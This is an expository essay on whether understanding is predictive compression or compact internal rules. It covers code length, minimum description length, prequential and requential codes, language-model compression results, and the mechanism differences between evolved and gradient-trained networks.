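# Predictive compression and compact internal rules: which one does understanding require?

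## How prediction, code length and the two-part code are related

Data compression means rewriting data in fewer bits than a plain record would take. When the compression is lossless, a receiver can recover the original exactly, and the number of bits in the compressed version is the code length of the data. Compression works only when the data have some pattern. A string of 0001 repeated 2,500 times can be reduced to a one-line instruction, but a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses can't be expected to shrink much.

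Since the 1960s, some theorists have treated learning as a kind of compression, because finding a pattern in data makes it possible to describe the data more briefly. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, equates learning with finding regularity, so the more people can compress a data set, the more they have learned about it. The claim that understanding is compression is stronger and vaguer. Judging it requires a few ideas from information theory, starting with the link between probability and code length.

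### Likely events get short codes

Suppose a sender transmits letters as 0s and 1s with no commas between them. The receiver can tell where each letter ends if no codeword is the beginning of another. A code with this property is called a prefix code. In Grünwald's example, the codewords are 0 for a, 10 for b and 11 for c, so the string 01011 can only be read as abc.

Short codewords are scarce because no codeword may begin with another. If 0 stands for the symbol a, no other codeword may begin with 0, so that choice uses up half of all possible bit strings. In general, a codeword of L bits uses up a share of 2^−L. The shares cannot add up to more than 1 (the Kraft inequality), so once they reach 1, the sender can shorten one codeword only by lengthening another. Probabilities also add up to 1, and the average message is shortest when each event's share equals its probability. An event of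 probability p then gets a codeword of −log₂ p bits, which is called the event's surprisal. The surprisal is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8, about 10 bits for 1/1,000, and 0 bits for a certain event. Picking out one of M equally likely options takes log₂ M bits.

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) gives an example in which the ideal codeword lengths are whole numbers of bits. Four letters occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and get the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. This code averages 1.75 bits per letter, against 2 bits for a code that treats all four alike. The saving depends on the probabilities being right. If the four letters were equally common, the same code would average 2.25 bits, which is worse than making no prediction at all.

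A pattern doesn't have to be exact to shorten the code. If a fifth of the symbols in a 10,000-bit string are 1s, in no particular order, a code that uses this fact needs about 0.72 bits per symbol, or about 7,200 bits in total. For fair coin tosses, Grünwald shows that the chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million with any code chosen before the tosses.

Most predictors work through a sequence item by item, giving a probability for each item in the light of those before it. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of these, and since logarithms turn products into sums, the code length of the sequence is the sum of the surprisals:

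−log₂ P(x₁…xₙ) = −log₂ P(x₁) − log₂ P(x₂|x₁) − … − log₂ P(xₙ|x₁…xₙ₋₁)

Dividing this total by n gives the cross-entropy loss, the average number of bits the model needs per item. Cross-entropy is the expected code length when the data follow one distribution and the predictions come from another, and it is lowest when the two match. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out that developers already train language models to minimize this quantity. Developers usually use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. If training lowers the loss by 0.1 bits per word on a million-word text, the compressed text becomes 100,000 bits shorter.

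### Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor

Surprisals are rarely whole numbers, but no codeword can be 0.15 bits long. *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression* (Witten, Neal and Cleary, 1987) explains that Huffman coding, an older method, can waste up to one bit per symbol because it gives every symbol its own codeword. Arithmetic coding avoids this by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1.

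Delétang and colleagues illustrate arithmetic coding with the message AIXI, written in an alphabet of A, I and X. The predictor first gives A a probability of 0.45, I 0.3 and X 0.25. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 into stretches of those lengths and keeps the one from 0 to 0.45, because the message begins with A. After an A, the predictor gives A 0.2, I 0.6 and X 0.2. The sender divides the remaining stretch in those proportions and keeps the part for I, from 0.09 to 0.36. Its length, 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, is the probability of the message so far. Two more steps, for X and I, leave the stretch from 0.322 to 0.341.

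The sender now has to name some place inside that stretch. The sender halves the line repeatedly, writing 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper. Seven halvings give 0101010, which marks out the numbers from about 0.328 to 0.336. All of them lie inside the stretch, so these seven bits are the compressed message. Four letters stored in the ordinary way take 32 bits. The stretch is 0.019 long, so the summed surprisal is about 5.7 bits, which is rounded up to seven only once per message. With exact arithmetic, the excess stays under two bits even for a message of a million symbols.

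To decode, the receiver runs the same predictor. The number is below 0.45, so the first letter is A. The receiver feeds A to the predictor and gets the next set of probabilities. The number is between 0.09 and 0.36, so the second letter is I. The sender and receiver must also agree on how to mark the end of the message.

The probabilities can come from any source, such as a list of letter frequencies or a neural network, as long as both sides have the same one and it gives them identical numbers. All the gains come from better prediction, because a higher probability leaves a longer stretch, which takes fewer bits to name. A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, an ordinary file compressor, by giving more probability to continuations that added less to the length of the compressed file.

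### Counting the model as well

In the AIXI example, the receiver already had the predictor, and the code length didn't include the bits needed to send it. If we don't count those bits, any data set is trivial to compress. As Grünwald notes, someone who has already seen a sequence can always design a code that represents it as the single digit 1, but this only moves the information into the code.

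Kolmogorov complexity is one way to count everything. It is the length of the shortest program, in some general-purpose programming language, that prints the data and then halts. Changing the language changes this length by at most a constant that does not grow with the data. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every data set.

The statistician Jorma Rissanen found a more practical way. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, started from the fact that the number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the model one assumes, and proposed choosing the model that makes this number smallest. According to Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, that paper introduced both the term minimum description length (MDL) and the analysis of the two-part code. A two-part code first states a model M, which takes L(M)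 bits, and then states the data D with the model's help, which takes L(D|M) bits. The second length is the summed surprisal again, −log₂ P(D|M). The MDL principle is to prefer the model with the smallest total,

L(M) + L(D|M).

In *Minimum Description Length Principle*, Roos says the key idea is that the length of the model and the length of the data encoded with it are both measured in bits. A more complicated model is therefore justified only if it shortens the encoded data by at least as many bits as it adds to the model's description.

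If a coin lands heads in 510 of 1,000 tosses, a fair-coin model encodes the results in 1,000 bits. A model with a bias of 0.51 saves about 0.3 bits, but the sender also has to state the bias. Rissanen showed that the best precision for such a number is about 1/√n for n observations, which takes roughly ½ log₂ n bits, here about 5. The total goes up, so MDL selects the fair coin even though the other model has the lower loss on these tosses. For the 10,000-bit string with a fifth of 1s, stating the bias takes under 7 bits and saves nearly 2,800.

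L(D|M) is better defined than L(M). Grünwald writes that for a model that assigns probabilities, there is only one reasonable choice of L(D|M). L(M) depends on the description language, because the same model can be short in one language and very long in another. Statisticians have since developed versions of MDL that avoid writing out a particular model. Some use a single code for a whole family of models. In a prequential code, sender and receiver train the same model step by step on the data already sent, so the sender never has to transmit its final state. The model's description length is still easiest to see in the two-part form, and it is large for language models with billions of parameters.

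Grünwald also argues that MDL is a strategy for drawing conclusions from limited data, and that the model it favors can grow more complex as the data accumulate. He rejects a common reading of MDL as the belief that the world is simple.

### The addition table modulo 113

A small example keeps all the quantities in view. To add two numbers modulo 113, add them in the usual way and take the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. Let a and b each run from 0 to 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, and each has one answer between 0 and 112. (Researchers have also trained small neural networks on this kind of task.)

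The data D are the 12,769 answers, listed in an order the sender and receiver have agreed on, so the pairs need no bits. To a receiver who doesn't know the pattern, each answer is equally likely to be any of 113 numbers, so sending it takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits, and the whole list takes about 87,000 bits. We compare three ways to send it.

| Way of sending the answers | Model length | Data length given the model | Total | Loss per answer |
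|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model, all 113 answers equally likely | about 0 bits | about 87,000 bits | about 87,000 bits | 6.82 bits |
| Lookup table | about 87,000 bits | 0 bits | about 87,000 bits | 0 bits |
| The rule (a+b)%113 | 72 bits | 0 bits | 72 bits | 0 bits |

A lookup table stores a separate answer for each input, with no procedure connecting them. Once the receiver has the table, every answer is certain and the loss falls from 6.82 bits to zero. The total code length stays the same because L(M) grows by as much as L(D|M) shrinks. The rule is nine characters long, or 72 bits at 8 bits a character (the percent sign means "take the remainder"). It also brings the loss to zero, and it is the only one of the three that shortens the total, by a factor of about 1,200.

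Shannon noticed that the digits of pi don't need to be sent over a channel, since a second machine at the far end could compute them. The two-part code also includes the bits that tell the receiver which machine to build.

The figure of 72 bits assumes that the receiver already has an interpreter, a program that can carry out the rule. The whole table takes only about 11 kilobytes, and the interpreter for a full programming language can easily be larger, so counting it could wipe out the saving. But the interpreter stays the same size as the table grows. With 1,009 in place of 113, the table takes about 10 million bits and the rule ten characters. For a large enough table, the rule and interpreter together are shorter than the table, however large the interpreter is. The interpreter's fixed size is the constant from Kolmogorov complexity.

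When the answers contain no errors, the lookup table and the rule both have zero loss, so loss cannot distinguish them. When there are errors, the lookup table has the lower loss. For example, if a clerk has miscopied 100 of the 12,769 answers at random and the sender must transmit the list as it stands, the lookup table reproduces the errors and its loss stays at zero. The rule gets those 100 answers wrong, so the sender has to list the exceptions at about 20 bits each, for the position and the wrong value. That raises the loss to about 0.16 bits per answer. However, the rule and its exceptions still take only about 2,100 bits in total, against 87,000 for the lookup table.

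### Three readings of "understanding is compression"

The slogan can mean at least three things, and the addition table example shows how some of them differ. On the predictive reading, to compress is to achieve low loss, so the lookup table compresses the clean answers as well as the rule does, and the miscopied ones better. On the total-length reading, to compress is to make L(M) + L(D|M) short, and the lookup table has compressed nothing.

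On the compact-rule reading, compression requires the model to get from input to output by a compact rule, a single short procedure that produces the answers for a whole class of cases. This differs from the total-length reading because L(M) + L(D|M) is a number of bits, and two models can have similar totals but use quite different steps. The two readings look like one idea in the example of (a+b)%113 because that expression meets the conditions of all three readings. A claim that understanding is compression could therefore refer to a small error, a short total length or a compact rule.

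## What a low loss measures and what it leaves out

On the predictive reading, a model has compressed its data well if its loss is low. Developers have a practical reason to care about loss, since models with lower loss also do better on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, which are not usually described as compression tasks.

### Low loss goes with high test scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared how well 31 public language models compress text with their average scores on 12 benchmarks, a stand-in for intelligence. They measured compression as the number of bits per character each model needed to encode recent web pages, program code and mathematics papers, using about 100 million characters of each. Scores rose as bits per character fell, and the relationship was close to a straight line, with a correlation of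 −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect line). The line typically missed a model's score by about 3 percentage points.

The fit depended on matching the text to the task. The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues tried to predict mathematics scores from web pages, or general knowledge from code. They also left the Qwen family of models out of the mathematics fit, because a statistical check suggested that its training data had included benchmark questions.

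That kind of leak matters here because a model that has stored the test answers is a lookup table. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) reduce the risk by testing models on newly published text. Their July 2026 data set has 7,000 samples in 14 categories, including fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. They tested 80 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and computed each one's ideal code length as a percentage of the text's size. The best, a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, averaged 6.0%, while a Falcon model with half a billion averaged 9.9%. Models that compressed the technical text better also tended to score higher on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions. The rank correlation between code length and MMLU score was −0.88.

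A model that had only memorized passages couldn't do well on text written after its training ended. Tan and colleagues can't guarantee that every sample was new to every model, but a pure lookup table is a poor explanation of these results. The models must have learned patterns that carry over to new text. We can't tell from the average loss whether those patterns are a few compact rules or many partial ones. Models with the same average can also have different strengths. After Tan and colleagues adjusted for each model's overall score, models that did unusually well on scientific papers also tended to do so on code (a correlation of 0.84), but performance on code had almost no correlation with performance on news (−0.02).

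Much of the improvement comes with size. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to their 80 models,

compression rate = 3.2 × P^−0.29 + 5.3,

where P is the number of parameters in billions and the rate is a percentage. On this curve, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the rate from about 8.5% to 7.0%. The extra 9 billion parameters appear nowhere in the rate, because Tan and colleagues exclude the cost of storing the model. Huang and colleagues leave it out too. They acknowledge that, strictly, the parameters should count, but they argue that the cost becomes negligible when the model compresses enough text.

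### Adding the weights

How much text is enough depends on the model. Delétang and colleagues stored each of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in 2 bytes and added their total size to the compressed size of 1 gigabyte (GB) of Wikipedia. The table gives the results as percentages of the original size. LZMA2 is a stronger file compressor than gzip. The researchers trained the smallest network themselves, on the first tenth of the same text.

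| Compressor | Text alone | Text and model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Network with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla's weights take up 140 GB, but using them to compress the data saves less than 1 GB. When the compressed size includes the model, the small network is the best compressor in the table and the two large models are by far the worst. Compressing the weights barely helps. Delétang and colleagues ran gzip on the weights of a 38-million-parameter network, and the file shrank by only 8%.

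The size of the weights is fixed, however, while the saving grows with the amount of text. Chinchilla saves 0.323 − 0.083 = 0.24 GB per gigabyte compared with gzip, so it offsets its 140 GB of weights after about 580 GB of text, if it keeps compressing at the same rate. Llama 2 offsets its weights after about 60 GB. Chinchilla saves only 0.006 GB per gigabyte compared with Llama 2, so it needs about 21,000 GB of text to offset its additional 126 GB of weights. For any smaller collection, Chinchilla has the lower loss but Llama 2 has the shorter total length.

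One version of this comparison puts gzip at a disadvantage by making it compress the text in separate 2,048-byte pieces, as the language models did. Gzip then reduces the text to only 48.1% of its original size, and Chinchilla breaks even after about 350 GB. Changing the competing compressor or the way the text is divided shifts the break-even point by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the tenfold difference in size between the two models' weights.

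### Repeating the training instead of sending the weights

There is a good reply to this whole calculation. The weights are the result of a computation, and a receiver who can repeat the computation doesn't need the result. A prequential code works this way:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a network, its starting weights, a training procedure and a seed for the random number generator, so that both will make the same random choices.
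2. The sender encodes the first item of data with the untrained network's probabilities, which are poor, so the item costs many bits.
3. The receiver decodes the item. Both sides train their networks on it and end up with identical weights.
4. The sender encodes the next item with the improved network, and the two sides continue until the receiver has all the data.

The total is the sum of the surprisals, each computed before the network has trained on the item in question. If a model goes through its training data once, this sum is the area under its training loss curve. The only extra cost is the program that sets up and trains the network, and that program is tiny compared with the weights. At the end the receiver has both the data and the trained model. (Delétang and colleagues mention this alternative but did not use it, because sender and receiver would each have to train the model.)

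*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares both kinds of code on image classification. The receiver already has the images and needs only the labels. MNIST has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10 has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Way of sending the labels | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
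| No model, all ten labels equally likely | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part code, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part code, compressed network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The figures for the two-part codes cover only the weights, so the full totals would be higher. Sending the labels without a model would have taken fewer bits than using either of those codes. With the prequential code, an MNIST label takes about 0.07 bits, compared with 3.3 without a model. Blier and Ollivier conclude that a large number of parameters is no obstacle to compression.

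The early items take many bits to encode. On CIFAR10, the best network needed about 1,000 images to beat a uniform guess on the next label, and about 5,000 before its total code length fell below the uniform code's. The length of a prequential code therefore depends on how quickly a network learns as well as how accurate it ends up.

Memorizing also doesn't reduce the prequential code length. A large network can fit random labels, but Blier and Ollivier prove that these are no more compressible than coin tosses. In the prequential code, the sender encodes each label before the network has trained on it, so storing the label afterwards doesn't shorten its code. On the addition table modulo 113, no pair comes up twice, so a learner that only stores answers still needs 87,000 bits. A learner that works out the pattern after 3,000 answers needs about 20,500 bits for those and almost none for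 the rest. Both learners finish with zero loss on the answers they have seen, despite their very different prequential totals.

Suppose a third learner uses hundreds of partial rules but gives the same probabilities as the second learner at every step. Its prequential code has the same length, because the length depends only on these probabilities. So comparing code lengths can distinguish a learner that generalizes from one that doesn't, but not two learners that generalize equally well by different means.

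Prequential coding makes it plausible to call language models good compressors of their own training data. Jack Rae, then at OpenAI, argued for a link between compression and learning in his 2023 talk *Compression for AGI* (artificial general intelligence). According to the abstract that Fu (2023) circulated in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, statistical models learn more when they compress their source data better. If the compressed size includes the weights, a bigger model can easily look like a worse compressor. In the prequential code, a bigger model whose loss falls faster gives a shorter total, however many weights it has.

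The *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, usually known as the Hutter Prize, is a public contest with similar accounting. It rewards programs that shrink the same gigabyte of Wikipedia. Its rules add the length of the decompression program to that of the compressed file, and one form of entry counts the program twice. According to the contest's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the program's length includes L(M), so any trained weights shipped with an entry are added to its total. An entry can leave the weights out by training the network while decoding, but the program then has to finish within 50 hours and use no more than 10 GB of memory. The total to beat is 109,685,197 bytes, about 11% of the original. Chinchilla's 8.3% is lower only because it excludes the model's 140 GB of weights.

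The commentary *hutter prize* argues that the contest tests the wrong regime, because one gigabyte of text is too little, and its computing limits are too strict, for the advantages of large models to show.

### How many of the bits describe the model

By the end of a prequential transmission the receiver can rebuild the trained model, so the bits must contain enough information to fix its weights. They also contain everything unpredictable in the data. To estimate the model's share, one can take the total and subtract what the same data would have cost if the final model had been available from the start:

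L(M) ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(xᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_final(xᵢ)].

Here Pᵢ is the model just before it trains on item xᵢ. On a graph of loss against training time, this quantity is the area under the curve and above the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the final model's length in the same way. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use the area as a rough measure of epiplexity. Epiplexity is the length of the model in the best two-part code available to an observer with limited computing time. The area is near zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once and then stays flat. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

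The addition table shows how loose the estimate can be. For a learner that finds the rule after 3,000 answers, the area is about 20,500 bits, although the rule (a+b)%113 takes only 72 bits. The area measures what this learner needed to find the rule, so a learner that found the same rule sooner would have a smaller area.

Another problem is that if the learner has memorized its data, the result depends on which data we use to measure the final loss. Suppose a learner that only stores answers has seen half of the table. Its final loss on that half is zero, so the formula gives about 43,500 bits, which is a fair figure for the stored answers. Its loss on the other half is still 6.82 bits per answer, and if we subtract that instead, the area is zero. Finzi and colleagues note that the distinction between these losses can matter when a model overfits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable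 Predictors* (2026) focuses on information that generalizes. It defines "information absorbed" as predictive compression by a particular learning procedure, not as information about meaning or the model's internal representations.

Finzi and colleagues also caution that both terms in the subtraction are upper limits on the true shortest lengths, so their difference needn't be an upper limit on anything. The argument also doesn't produce a code for the model that a receiver could decode in a known time. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that every bit in a prequential code encodes data, with no separate section for the weights.

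Yang and colleagues define regret as the difference between the prequential length and the final model's code length. They prove that when the trained network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper limit on the description length of its weights, provided the code for weights is tailored to the training procedure. Such a code gives short codewords to weights that the procedure often produces. The theorem supports using regret as a measure of description length, but that length is relative to the training procedure.

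*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) instead constructs a code for a model alone. It uses two networks: a teacher, which trains on real data, and a student, which is the model the receiver will end up with. The student trains only on text generated from its own probabilities. At each step, the sender and receiver use the student and a shared random seed to generate the same numbered list of candidate texts. The sender, who also has the teacher, selects one by a rule that makes the selected texts follow the teacher's probabilities. The sender transmits that text's number, and both sides train the student on the text. The receiver never needs the teacher or the real data.

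The cost of a step is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student,

KL(Q‖P) = the average of log₂ Q(x)/P(x) over texts x drawn from the teacher,

where Q is the teacher's probability and P the student's. If the teacher typically gives a text 1,000 times the probability that the student does, the number takes about 10 bits. If the two networks agree, almost any candidate will do and the message costs next to nothing. A prequential code, by contrast, goes on paying for the unpredictable part of every sentence long after the model has stopped learning.

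Qiu and colleagues trained networks with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words, or pixels in their image data). Their code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code, and its total length was less than 4 bits per parameter. The prequential code was longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each, so it was useless as a description of the model.

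They also found that larger models can have shorter descriptions. When every model had to reach the same loss, the requential code got shorter as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. File size is therefore a bad guide to how much a network has learned from its data. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from the extra computation larger models use in encoding and decoding.

The requential code still overstates what the final student contains. It records everything the student learned during training, including whatever it later forgot, so the code's length can only grow. The code describes the student, not the teacher, whose predictions differ slightly. Sending a model this way would usually be impractical, because the number of candidates the sender must search doubles with each additional bit of divergence. Qiu and colleagues compute the length without sending anything.

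### Short descriptions and predictions on new data

Knowing that a model has a short description is useful even if nobody wants to transmit it. There are at most 2^L different models with descriptions of L bits, so if L is small there are few candidates. A bad model can do well on the training examples by luck, but if there are only a few candidates it's unlikely that any of them has been so lucky. Statisticians turn this argument into a generalization bound, a limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. For error rates, the version that Qiu and colleagues quote is

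error on new data ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Here n is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the chance the bound fails. With a million examples and δ at 1%, a description of 10,000 bits guarantees that the error on new data is at most 6 percentage points above the training error. For a description of a million bits, that limit rises to 59 points, which is close to no guarantee.

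For large language models, L has to be small compared with an enormous file of weights. One way to reduce L is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a meaningful bound for Llama 2 with its weights cut to 2 bits. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that such a bound applies to the compressed model and may not hold for the original.

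*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) looks at models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common way of dividing a fixed computing budget between model size and data. At this ratio, the information stored per parameter and the variation in loss from token to token both seem to fall as models grow. Both trends lower the guaranteed limit on the gap between training loss and loss on new text. Qiu and colleagues later used their requential code in the same kind of bound. The result was tighter than a bound based on 4-bit weights, even when they assumed that cutting the weights to 4 bits did no harm, and it became tighter for larger models.

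The bound also gets worse when a model memorizes its training data. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but its description grew so quickly that the bound was best after about one pass. Yang and colleagues found that regret, which can be computed without test data, correlated at 0.9 or above with the gap between training and test performance on both CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

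These results support the total-length reading over the predictive one, at least where a model's loss is known only for its training data. But the guarantee covers only the model's error on new data of the same kind, and it is the same for any two models with equal training error and length, however they reach their answers.

### Why the shortest total can include a large model

Counting the model's own length as part of the compressed size often favors a few simple rules when the data set is small. On a very large data set, the model's length is too small a share of the total to have that effect.

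Suppose a corpus has 15 trillion tokens. Sending Chinchilla's 70 billion weights along with it, at 16 bits each, adds about 0.075 bits per token to the message. If adding a mechanism for one special case to some model lowers the loss by a millionth of a bit per token, it saves 15 million bits over the whole corpus. MDL therefore favors the addition as long as describing it takes less than 15 million bits, which is nearly two megabytes, or more than 900,000 weights at 16 bits each. The special case can be rare, since saving one bit once in every million tokens is enough.

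Storing much rarer facts can also shorten the total description. If a fact takes 1,000 bits to store and saves 10 bits each time it is relevant, the savings equal the storage after 100 appearances in 15 trillion tokens. A model that minimizes L(M) + L(D|M) on such a corpus should therefore hold an enormous number of special cases, which is the growth in complexity that Grünwald expects as data accumulate.

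Under MDL, a compact rule still scores better than a longer model that predicts the data equally well. If the corpus contains more than about 12,800 sums modulo 113, including the addition table in the model shortens the total description. But the rule for modular addition saves just as many bits on those sums and is almost 87,000 bits shorter than the table.

A developer who measured only the total length in bits could not tell whether the model used the table or the rule. At a loss of 2 bits per token, the corpus takes 30 trillion bits, and replacing the table with the rule shortens the total by about three parts in a billion. Changing the random seed could easily change the total by more. A short total is therefore good evidence that a model has found real patterns in its data, but it doesn't show whether the model looks up the answer to a particular task or works it out.

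## Compact storage, compact functions and compact mechanisms

So far L(M) has been a single number, but the length of a model can mean at least three things:

- the storage length, which is the number of bits in the file that holds the model;
- the function length, which is the number of bits in the shortest description of the model's input-output function, whatever steps that description uses;
- the mechanism length, which is the number of bits it takes to describe the steps the model itself carries out, including any stored data those steps consult.

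The storage, function and mechanism lengths of the rule (a+b)%113 are all about 72 bits, so they are easy to confuse. The 140 GB of Chinchilla's weights is only a storage length.

The function length can't be much greater than the storage length or the mechanism length, because a file, together with a program that can run it, already describes the function, and so does a full account of the steps. Both descriptions can be far longer than the shortest one, and no general method can find the shortest one, for the same reason that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

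### How the three lengths come apart

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has 8,320 weights, which take up about 266,000 bits at 32 bits each. The function they were meant to learn can be written as max(t), which takes six characters, or 48 bits.

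The mechanism is nearly as simple, although each network is stored in a large file. A transformer's attention step sets how much each input contributes to the output. These networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so the largest usually dominates, and another part of the network copies it to the output.

On average, the networks follow the rule on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs, which leaves about 13,000 mistakes. Listing these at about 30 bits each would take more bits than storing the weights. The 48 bits therefore describe the rule that the networks approximate, and describing the exact function they compute, mistakes included, may take many more bits.

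A small file can also contain no rule. Suppose someone settles 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and stores the answers in 1,000 bits. The file is 266 times smaller than one of the transformers. The procedure for using it is short (find the question's number and read the bit), but answering all the questions requires all 1,000 bits, so they count towards the mechanism length. The function length is also about 1,000 bits, because coin tosses have no pattern.

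Equal outputs don't guarantee equal steps, either. One program finds the largest of four numbers by going through the list and remembering the largest so far. Another counts down from 63 and stops at the first number in the list. Both programs are a few lines long. They agree on every input, so they have exactly the same function length, and a user who saw only the answers couldn't tell which one was running.

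### Short and unifying are different properties

A description is short if it takes few bits, and a component is unifying if the model reuses it across many cases. The file of coin tosses is short but not unifying, because nothing in it helps answer more than one question. A table of a million sine values is long, but it is unifying if a navigation program uses it in every calculation. The compact-rule reading requires both properties, because the rule must be a single short procedure that covers a whole class of cases.

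To test whether a mechanism is short, one can fix a description language, count the bits the mechanism takes, and compare the total with that of a plain table of the same answers. To test whether a component is unifying, one has to change it and see which answers change, and how. For sums modulo 113, changing one entry in the table alters one answer, while changing the 113 in the rule to 112 alters 6,441 of the 12,769 answers, nearly all of them by one.

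In testing whether a network reuses a mechanism, how its answers change matters as much as how many change. Damage to the last layer can spoil all the outputs, even if the network stores every answer separately. Altered answers that still share a pattern are evidence of reuse.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to pairs of networks with the same output. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A Picbreeder network takes the position of a pixel and returns its color, so running it on every pixel draws a picture, and the picture shows everything the network does. Users picked the pictures they liked from 15 at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm made altered copies of the networks behind them, sometimes adding neurons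 or connections. There was no target picture. One result was a skull.

Kumar and colleagues then tried to train a second network to draw the same skull by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. All three attempts with the evolved network's sparse wiring failed, so they rebuilt the evolved network in regular layers, adding neurons that only pass values along. The rebuilt network performs the same computation with more neurons, another case of storage growing while the mechanism stays the same. They gave a copy of the rebuilt network random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps on a 256 × 256 version of the skull. Its picture looks identical to the evolved network's.

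The two networks have the same number of weights and compute virtually the same function, so they differ mainly in mechanism. Each neuron's response to every pixel can also be drawn as a picture, which makes the steps visible. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The whole network uses only 24 distinct internal pictures. The trained network has a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two sides of the skull become symmetric only at the output.

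Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and most changes kept the skull symmetric. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and usually broke the symmetry. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side.

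They call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do what one part could do for both sides, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which represents each regularity once and lets independent features change separately.

Kumar and colleagues argue that a factored representation is different from a compressed one. The shortest network that draws one particular skull needs no separate control for opening the jaw, because the jaw never moves. A mechanism could therefore be short and unifying without being easy to adapt. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the result in causal terms, saying that two representations can be observationally equivalent but behave differently under intervention.

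The trained network might be well organized in a way that single neurons don't reveal, because a meaningful feature can be spread over many neurons. Kumar and colleagues looked for such features with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons that vary most. The patterns became slightly tidier but stayed far from those of the evolved network. They acknowledge that this is only one of many ways to recombine the neurons, so they also varied weights along random combined directions, which doesn't depend on choosing the right combination. The contrast between the two networks remained in that test.

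Fracturing does not require the networks' mix of unusual neuron types, such as sine and Gaussian functions, since networks built only from standard ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs) were fractured too. The choice of examples is also a concern, because Kumar and colleagues selected the weight changes they display. They aimed to show both networks at their best and published the full set, but they still judge by eye whether a change is meaningful.

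A more serious problem is that the two networks differ in much more than the training algorithm. Picbreeder's users chose among altered copies at every step, so a network whose small changes gave sensible pictures was more likely to have descendants. Kumar and colleagues later tested for something close to this property by changing the weights. The trained network was fitted to one picture, and nothing in its training rewarded sensible variations on it. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Woolley and Stanley, in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced larger networks than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than gradient descent. The experiment did not include a network trained on many skulls, and Kumar and colleagues accept that more examples or a different training penalty might produce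 a unified mechanism.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as a sign that it has separate mechanisms for addition, but a single mechanism would also fail if another part of the network passed it the wrong numbers. GPT-4 gets both sums right, though they point out that this doesn't show whether its mechanism is unified.

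The skull example is therefore good evidence that networks with identical outputs can have different mechanisms, since one pair is enough to establish this, but it is weak evidence that gradient descent usually produces fractured mechanisms.

### Scoring a dictionary of features

Pictures of neurons don't give a description length in bits, and any such length depends on the description language. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) explains that, with an optimal code, a model's length is the negative logarithm of its prior probability, so choosing a language amounts to deciding in advance which models are plausible.

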